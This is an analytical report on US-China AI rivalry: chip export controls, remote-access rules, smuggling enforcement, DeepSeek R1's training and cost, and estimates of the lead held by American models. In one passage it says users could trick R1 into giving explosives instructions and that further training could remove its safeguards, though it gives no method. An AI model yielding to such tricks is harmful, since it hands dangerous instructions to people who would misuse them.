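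The plan proposes more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Agencies are to remove rules that hold AI back and consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. They are also to speed up permits for data centers and power lines, encourage open-weight models, and sell American chips, models and software abroad as complete packages.

The plan gives safety less attention and treats it mostly as a matter of reliability and national security. The administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the plan, the center is to test frontier models for cyber risks and for whether they could help with biological or chemical weapons, and to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The plan also calls for research into how AI models reach their answers and how to control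 them, and for checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. US diplomats are to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules for AI, but the plan does not propose safety talks with China.

When Trump revoked Biden's order, he dropped a precaution in the name of American leadership, which is closer to racing than anything the Commission recommended. But his administration also had domestic reasons. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order, which Republicans attacked as a burden on business and a way to promote left-wing ideas about speech, so he might well have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

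By then, both parties agreed on the goal. Axios (2025) described a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" while neither Trump nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. That June, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, sent the Commerce Department his proposals under the heading *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He had first announced them at an exhibition run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the Commission's work. A year later, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the administration "rightly recognizes" that America must win.

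### Allison's case for winning

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and ruling powers, wrote one of the best-known arguments for treating AI as a race. Schmidt co-wrote an August 2020 version, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, while he was still leading the Commission. They argued that China was already America's full equal in applying AI and that, if nothing changed, it would catch up within about five years and then quickly pull ahead.

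Allison and Schmidt's evidence was mostly about scale. WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. China produced four times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States and filed two and a half times as many AI patents. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a facial recognition contest. Allison and Schmidt also thought that AI mattered more to China's rulers than to American leaders, because it could help the Communist Party keep control of 1.4 billion people.

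Some of these numbers are weak evidence about AI. People can pay for coffee with their phones without advanced AI, and Allison and Schmidt themselves warned that not all patents are equal. They expected China's data to give it the advantage if the next decade was mainly about putting existing AI to use, but expected America's researchers to give the US the advantage if the decade brought breakthroughs.

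Large language models were such a breakthrough, and American companies still make the best ones in 2026, so China has not pulled ahead at the frontier. Allison and Schmidt also claimed that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power", which looks wrong now that a shortage of chips is one of the main constraints on Chinese developers. Daniels and Chang were closer in *National Power After AI* (2021), where they suggested that access to computing power could become a new source of national strength.

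Allison and Schmidt were interested in cooperating with China as well as competing with it. They worried that AI might have no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, where each side's ability to destroy the other eventually made both more cautious. They recalled that Henry Stimson, the American war secretary in 1945, had considered sharing nuclear technology with the Soviet Union, and they asked whether the United States should explore something similar with China on military AI. As an example of rivals cooperating, they pointed out that Samsung was both Apple's fiercest competitor in smartphones and its largest supplier of parts. The Action Plan reflected their alarm about China but not their interest in cooperation.

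### The critics and the missile gap

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody actually races, because it makes other countries look like enemies and leaves less room to discuss what AI should be for. They also warned that a real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and bring rivals closer to war, and that winning could give the winner enormous power. Advocates of an American victory mostly discuss what China would do with such power and say much less about what an American government might do with it.

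The same year, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding made the more practical objection that one country's gain in AI need not be the other's loss. American and Chinese AI depended on many of the same researchers, investors and published ideas, so breaking those ties could hurt the United States too. Daniels and Chang added that a country can lose by adopting AI too eagerly, because every new system brings costs, accidents and weaknesses that an enemy can attack.

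Critics often compare the AI race to the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that drove the missile race of the 1950s. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Secret spy-plane photographs made President Eisenhower doubt that it existed, but he did not want to reveal them. Within weeks of Kennedy taking office, his defense secretary told reporters that there was no gap in Moscow's favor. Kennedy's government still built about 1,000 new missiles. This left the Soviet Union far behind, which was probably one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

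The story shows that a buildup based on a mistake can continue after the mistake becomes known. AI is similar in some ways, since many news reports described an arms race in 2018, when Ding's index put China far behind. In early 2021, CNAS (2021) found that the armed forces' use of AI looked more like "routine adoption of new technologies" than an arms race.

But the comparison with the missile gap has limits. The supposed gap was near enough in time for photographs to disprove it, while the Commission mostly warned about what China might achieve by 2031, which nobody can refute yet. Moscow also kept its missiles secret, whereas anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. These models are good, but not as good as the best American ones.

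Defenders of a tough policy can answer that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. Brookings quotes Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, who said that when China announces it will do whatever it takes to surpass the United States, "you're going to get a response". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in what governments and companies do. The Chinese military does want AI, and Chinese spies have stolen American technology, so a government would be foolish to ignore this for fear of sounding warlike.

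A government can respond to a real rival without treating everything as a race. The Brookings paper recommended what former Defense Secretary Robert Gates called a "small yard, high fence", which meant protecting a few important technologies very well and leaving most trade and research alone. The Commission's advice was closer to this than its language suggests. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* called for strict limits on chipmaking tools but opposed cutting most research ties with China, noting that 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed there afterwards. Many of them went to work for the American companies that were expected to outcompete China.

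## US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the best AI chips, or the tools to make them, without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, has revised them repeatedly, usually after buyers or sellers found a legal way around the last version. Trump loosened the controls in 2025, and his administration tightened them again in November 2026.

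The controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power. But American officials have never agreed on whether they want Chinese companies to go without American chips or to depend on them, and policy has alternated between the two goals.

### The rules of October 2022

The first rules covered AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) summarized them as limits on what China could develop and produce.

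An AI chip needed a license if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Data exchange speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

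BIS also restricted equipment for factories making processors at the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or better, and for those making advanced memory chips. American citizens and permanent residents needed a license to help such factories, and American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days.

Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. BIS extended the law to these chips through its "foreign direct product" rules, which treat a foreign-made chip as American if its makers used certain American technology, software or tools. Every advanced chip factory outside China depends on some of these. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the limits by designing its own AI chip and having TSMC make it.

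BIS officially justified the controls on military grounds, arguing that China would use advanced computing to design weapons, plan operations and monitor its own citizens. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

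These two aims call for different rules. Selling chips to a Chinese online retailer may be fine if the aim is only to keep them from the Chinese army, provided that someone can check where they end up. But if the US wants the largest possible lead, it shouldn't let the retailer have them either, especially if the retailer also builds AI models, as Alibaba does.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

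Nvidia needed about a month to produce a chip that it could sell to China without a license. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later reduced the link speed of its newer H100 to make the H800. Neither change reduced the chip's total processing performance (TPP).

The table gives approximate values for the main Nvidia chips in this dispute.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
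|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | License needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | License needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test, so a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license regardless of its link speed. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without that limit, a seller could have avoided the license requirement by splitting one powerful processor into several smaller ones.

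Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was only about a seventh of the H100's and just under 2,400, the threshold for BIS's lower tier of restrictions. BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 could move data in and out of memory faster than the H100. Training a model depends heavily on raw computation, while running a finished one often depends on how quickly the chip can fetch the model's parameters. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for answering users' questions.

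Nvidia broke no rules by designing chips just below the export limits, and companies can be expected to do this when they know exactly what the limits are.

### Memory, foundries and the Diffusion Rule

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and extended American control over more foreign-made equipment. AI processors need this memory, which consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. Chinese companies could still design AI processors, but they would have trouble finding memory fast enough to use those processors fully.

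The controls also had a gap at the factories that make chips. In 2024 analysts found processors made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI chips, although Washington had blacklisted Huawei years earlier. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company suspected of ordering the processors for Huawei. Sophgo denied doing so. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had good grounds to think otherwise.

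The same week, Biden's officials issued a far more ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It divided the world into tiers: close allies could buy American AI chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries stayed shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Its supporters wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but it offended many friendly governments in the middle tier.

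Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which took 18 months.

### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

Trump's officials tightened the controls in April 2025, when they told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 chip to China. But they changed their minds in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

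Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden features for tracking it or shutting it off, which Nvidia denied. Officials also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the H200 in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the decision into its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) the following month. The revision replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

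According to the law firm Pillsbury, a laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers, and buyers must keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. BIS said the change was needed to preserve American leadership in AI, the same reason Sullivan gave for the original restrictions.

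Chinese companies commented on a draft of these conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told House members in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared the draft with Nvidia. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments and passed them on, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether the government adopted any of the suggestions. Officials often consult the companies that a rule affects, but here those companies included the buyers that the conditions were meant to restrain.

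The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of them on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies.

A license only permits a shipment, so the number of chips delivered could be far lower than the number licensed. China has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make its companies use domestic chips, and many are sitting in Hong Kong, according to the Hindustan Times. Some did reach China. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October 2026, even though it was on an American blacklist.

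### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced AI chips may be able to rent access to them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Chinese developers used the chips over the internet, through data centers in those countries.

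In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that it needed to approve shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It remained unclear whether the controls covered renting chips until November 16, when BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later.

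Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

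An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit of 12 million therefore equals about 760 H100s, or the same number of H200s. TechCrunch put the figure at 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia also advertises double the 990 trillion figure for the H100, assuming that the chip can skip half of the calculations, but BIS does not count that shortcut, according to the technical note reprinted by Gomsa (2026).

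For comparison, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. The limit is a little over a third of that. The largest American clusters have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The law firm WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and points out that Biden's Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license.

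If all of the nearly 900,000 approved chips had been H200s, the administration would have licensed direct sales of about 1,200 times as much computing power as a data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one, because training requires chips that can exchange data quickly.

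The rule also affects chips that customers already own. If a data center begins renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. BIS will judge each application separately. If a data center does not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a forbidden use.

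BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media. The exemption will be difficult to apply because Alibaba and ByteDance have large recommendation systems and also build advanced AI models. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, also points out that BIS exempts these systems in the rule itself but tells their operators in the rule's introduction to get a license after 90 days.

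A BIS rule now requires a license for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report each shipment in a monthly filing. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other measures. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced processors made abroad. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this will immediately disrupt designers in Israel, an American ally, unless they already have approval.

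BIS's legal power to do all this is doubtful. It used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. It also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would have given it authority over remote access. A company that loses its Chinese customers could cite both facts in court.

BIS also now claims that these rentals have been illegal since 2023 if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. It has encouraged companies that may have broken the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

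The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. His resignation followed reports of a relationship with a Chinese executive who American officials allege had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy, and China denies that she was. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left. The affair may help explain the rule's timing, but it hardly explains the contents, since the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers had long expected it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

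### Smuggling and enforcement

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access provided 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips about 22 percent, as reported in Mint. If so, nearly half of that computing power came from chips that the United States did not want Chinese companies to have. The smuggling estimate is less certain because smugglers try not to leave records.

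If China lost all of its rented capacity and replaced none of it, its computing power would fall by about a quarter. Kahl estimates that American firms have roughly seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms. If his Chinese figure includes rented chips, losing them would raise the ratio to about nine to one. The actual change will probably be smaller, because some data centers will get licenses and others will ignore the rule.

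American prosecutors have accused one company of deceiving an inspector to hide smuggling. In December 2025 an American export officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check the company's Nvidia-powered servers. According to the indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors say it had bought at least $510 million worth of servers and sent them to China. The case is still open.

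Only eight such officers worked worldwide in 2025, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. The government plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and wants 65 by the end of 2027. More officers should help, but the new rule also gives smugglers more business. Industry officials expect some small data centers with only Chinese customers to disappear and send their chips to China.

Congress has been asking whether Nvidia did enough to keep AI chips from reaching China in violation of US rules. On December 1, 2026, four House members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China against the rules, which Huang had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News,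 *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Huang maintains that Nvidia obeys the law.

Teter answered questions the next day. Meeks concluded that no one at Nvidia was in charge of following the export rules, because Huang had pointed to Teter and Teter had said it wasn't him (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say*, 2026). Huang also appeared before a Senate committee on December 3. The House committees then released a record of his interview and called for a new export law by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026).

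Several bills are before Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licenses for chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location, which Nvidia has begun to make possible. Another bill would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools, and a bill on remote access could settle the doubts about BIS's authority.

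### How well China can replace American chips

The shortage is already affecting Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the shortage would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements are better evidence than most because company heads don't usually exaggerate their problems to investors.

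The big Chinese companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and income from other businesses. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors. Some developers may use middlemen to get computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

Whether China can do without American chips depends mainly on its factories. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and still can't produce the most advanced chips. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output works. Both companies have trouble getting the best chipmaking tools, so the restrictions on tools seem to be working as Washington intended.

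SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. That figure includes simple chips for cars and appliances, so it is weak evidence about AI chip production. Chinese analysts quoted in the report say that Huawei's chips can already handle much of the work of running existing models, but admit that the lack of the best lithography machines is a serious problem.

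The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But their market share can rise without any increase in production. For example, if Chinese companies sell 40 chips and foreign companies' sales fall from 60 to four, the Chinese share rises from 40 to about 90 percent, even though Chinese factories make no more chips and the country gets 44 chips instead of 100. The total computing power of the chips that Chinese factories make is a better measure of whether China is catching up.

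### Rare earths

China has answered American controls with export controls of its own. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced the memory restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, this time mainly in response to Trump's tariffs.

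The most serious clash began on September 29, 2025, when BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, affecting thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths. It claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, much like the American rules on foreign-made chips.

Both governments backed down within weeks as part of the trade truce. Beijing suspended its new controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its new ownership rule until November 9, 2026. China's retaliation therefore worked at least once. But the bureau issued the remote-access rule a year later, when Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still far below their earlier level.

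### Do the controls help?

In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Amodei also thinks that the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. They argue that AI developers need computing power, that China can't yet make enough of it, and that every chip an American company sells there reduces the American advantage.

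Huang replies that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Huawei can then use the income to improve its chips and eventually sell them worldwide. Chinese developers will also learn to write software for Huawei's chips, which will make it harder for Nvidia to win them back. Huang's financial interest in this argument doesn't make it wrong. Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

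Beijing's actions in 2026 weaken Huang's case. After Washington approved sales of the H200 to China, Beijing blocked them to protect Huawei's market, so American permission to sell could not have kept that market open. Beijing had also been trying to build a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and set up a large national investment fund for it in 2014.

Huang's defenders could answer that China learned from the earlier American controls not to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off. This is plausible. If so, the damage is already done, and selling more chips now would not restore China's confidence, particularly after four years of frequent rule changes.

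The restrictions on chipmaking tools are easier to defend than those on chips, because they limit how many chips China can make, whereas a ban on American chips increases demand for Chinese ones. Washington's policy in early 2026 of allowing H200 sales to China while restricting tools was therefore less contradictory than it looked, although it gave Chinese developers access to powerful chips in the meantime.

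Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. People who expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage within a few years will care most about China's current chip shortage, and will see it as a minor drawback if the Chinese chip industry catches up in 2035. Those who expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, will worry more about who supplies the world's chips by then.

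Restricting a rival's chips slows the rival down without making anyone less careful, so it is not in itself racing. But it does not require American developers to use a longer lead for safety work, and they may get some of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent. A small Chinese developer that has to release new models to survive may be tempted to use its scarce computing power for training and leave less for safety tests.

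The controls also make safety agreements harder to reach in some ways. When American politicians praise the controls for protecting a US lead, Beijing has reason to doubt that their purpose is only military. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) see the Nvidia hearings as a pretext for more restrictions. But the two governments have continued to meet as the rules tightened, so the controls have not made talks impossible.

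Chips that report their location could help verify a limit on AI training agreed between the US and China. When one country imposes such chips on the other, they look like tools for spying, which is what Chinese regulators suspected the H20 was. And if China learns to make enough good chips of its own, American chip rules will no longer provide a way to check what Chinese developers are doing.

Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese commitments on safety. The bills before Congress might prevent this, because their supporters want to stop any president from trading the controls away, though they are mostly thinking of deals over tariffs or soybeans.

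## DeepSeek and the size of the American lead

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model on math and programming tests. American chip controls were then more than two years old, and many people had expected Chinese developers to be further behind. Politicians and company heads have argued about the size of the American lead ever since. In September 2026, Trump put it at 12 to 18 months, according to Fakti's *US and China enter new phase of AI battle*. Most estimates based on publicly available models put it at three to seven months.

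### What R1 could do

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, a few months earlier without explaining in detail how it worked. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company started from V3, a model it had released in December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check.

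The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation. If a correct answer earns one point and four of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training made the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the high scores. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, although DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage. Its answers also became longer, and it checked its own work more often.

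This first version was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. DeepSeek added readable examples and more training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for o1. R1 was slightly behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent to 75.7) and far behind on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is difficult to use from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed.

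Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. They acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving instructions for making explosives and that further training could remove its safeguards. DeepSeek's own chat service has an extra filter, in which V3 reviews suspicious conversations. People who download R1 have to build their own filter, and DeepSeek cannot recall downloaded copies.

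### The reaction in January 2025

On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. Investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips if they could train such good models so cheaply. That has not happened so far. Nvidia later became the first company worth $5 trillion, according to PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*

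Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", using the comparison Kai-Fu Lee had made about AlphaGo and China. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices within days. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was less surprised. He wrote that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the usual fall in prices. He also wrote that export controls now mattered even more.

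The cost figure that alarmed investors was a month old by then, and it referred to V3.

### What the $5.6 million covered

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours that its H800 chips spent on the final training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
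| Training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek stated in the report that this left out earlier research and trial runs. The sum also leaves out:

- the purchase of the chips
- salaries
- the collection and cleaning of data
- the cost of running the finished model for users
- the training of an earlier R1-type model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning

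R1 cost another $294,000 by the same method, bringing the total to about $5.9 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Both figures can be right, because the smaller one covers only a single training run, while the larger one is closer to the cost of acquiring the capacity to do it.

DeepSeek's number is plausible, though some people suspected that the company had invented it. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.66 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, this is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, roughly a third of what an H800 can do at 16 bits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws,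 and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek was efficient, but comparisons with American companies often exaggerated its advantage. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated a claim that V3 had cost one-fiftieth as much as similar models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse, took 30.8 million GPU hours to train on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took.

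### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a score on a test and subtracting the date an American model first reached it from the date a Chinese model did. The result depends heavily on which test and score they choose.

The measured size of the American lead depends partly on the test. R1 matched o1 on AIME within weeks of o1's full release, but on SimpleQA it scored below GPT-4o, which was eight months old, so on that test R1 was more than eight months behind. The gap between Chinese and American models also tends to look smaller on public tests than on private ones, because developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident.

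The measured lead also depends on the starting date. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 had scored 74 percent on AIME but did not release the full model until December 5. R1 passed that score 46 days after the release and 130 days after the announcement. American companies use some models internally for months before selling them, and Chinese companies may do the same, so public releases are not enough to determine who has the best model internally.

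Many estimates of the American lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. This roughly tracks the gap between the countries because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. However, OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

The time a Chinese model takes to match one score is also a poor guide to how far ahead the leader is now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nine points ahead of both on the same index. Nobody can measure that gap in months until a Chinese model matches Fable 5's score.

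### Current estimates

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had been behind the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, or about seven points.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on April 20, 2026. The first American model to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so the lag was 153 days, or five months. But K2.6's true score could plausibly be as low as 148.4. GPT-5 had passed that level more than eight months before K2.6's release, so the lag could be more than eight months.

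Individual tests vary even more. In one Epoch test, models had to reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs of half-built pieces, and the open-weight models were about seven months behind (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*).

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* wrongly reported this as a finding about AI in general. Chinese models could be catching up at hacking even though Epoch found them falling slightly further behind overall.

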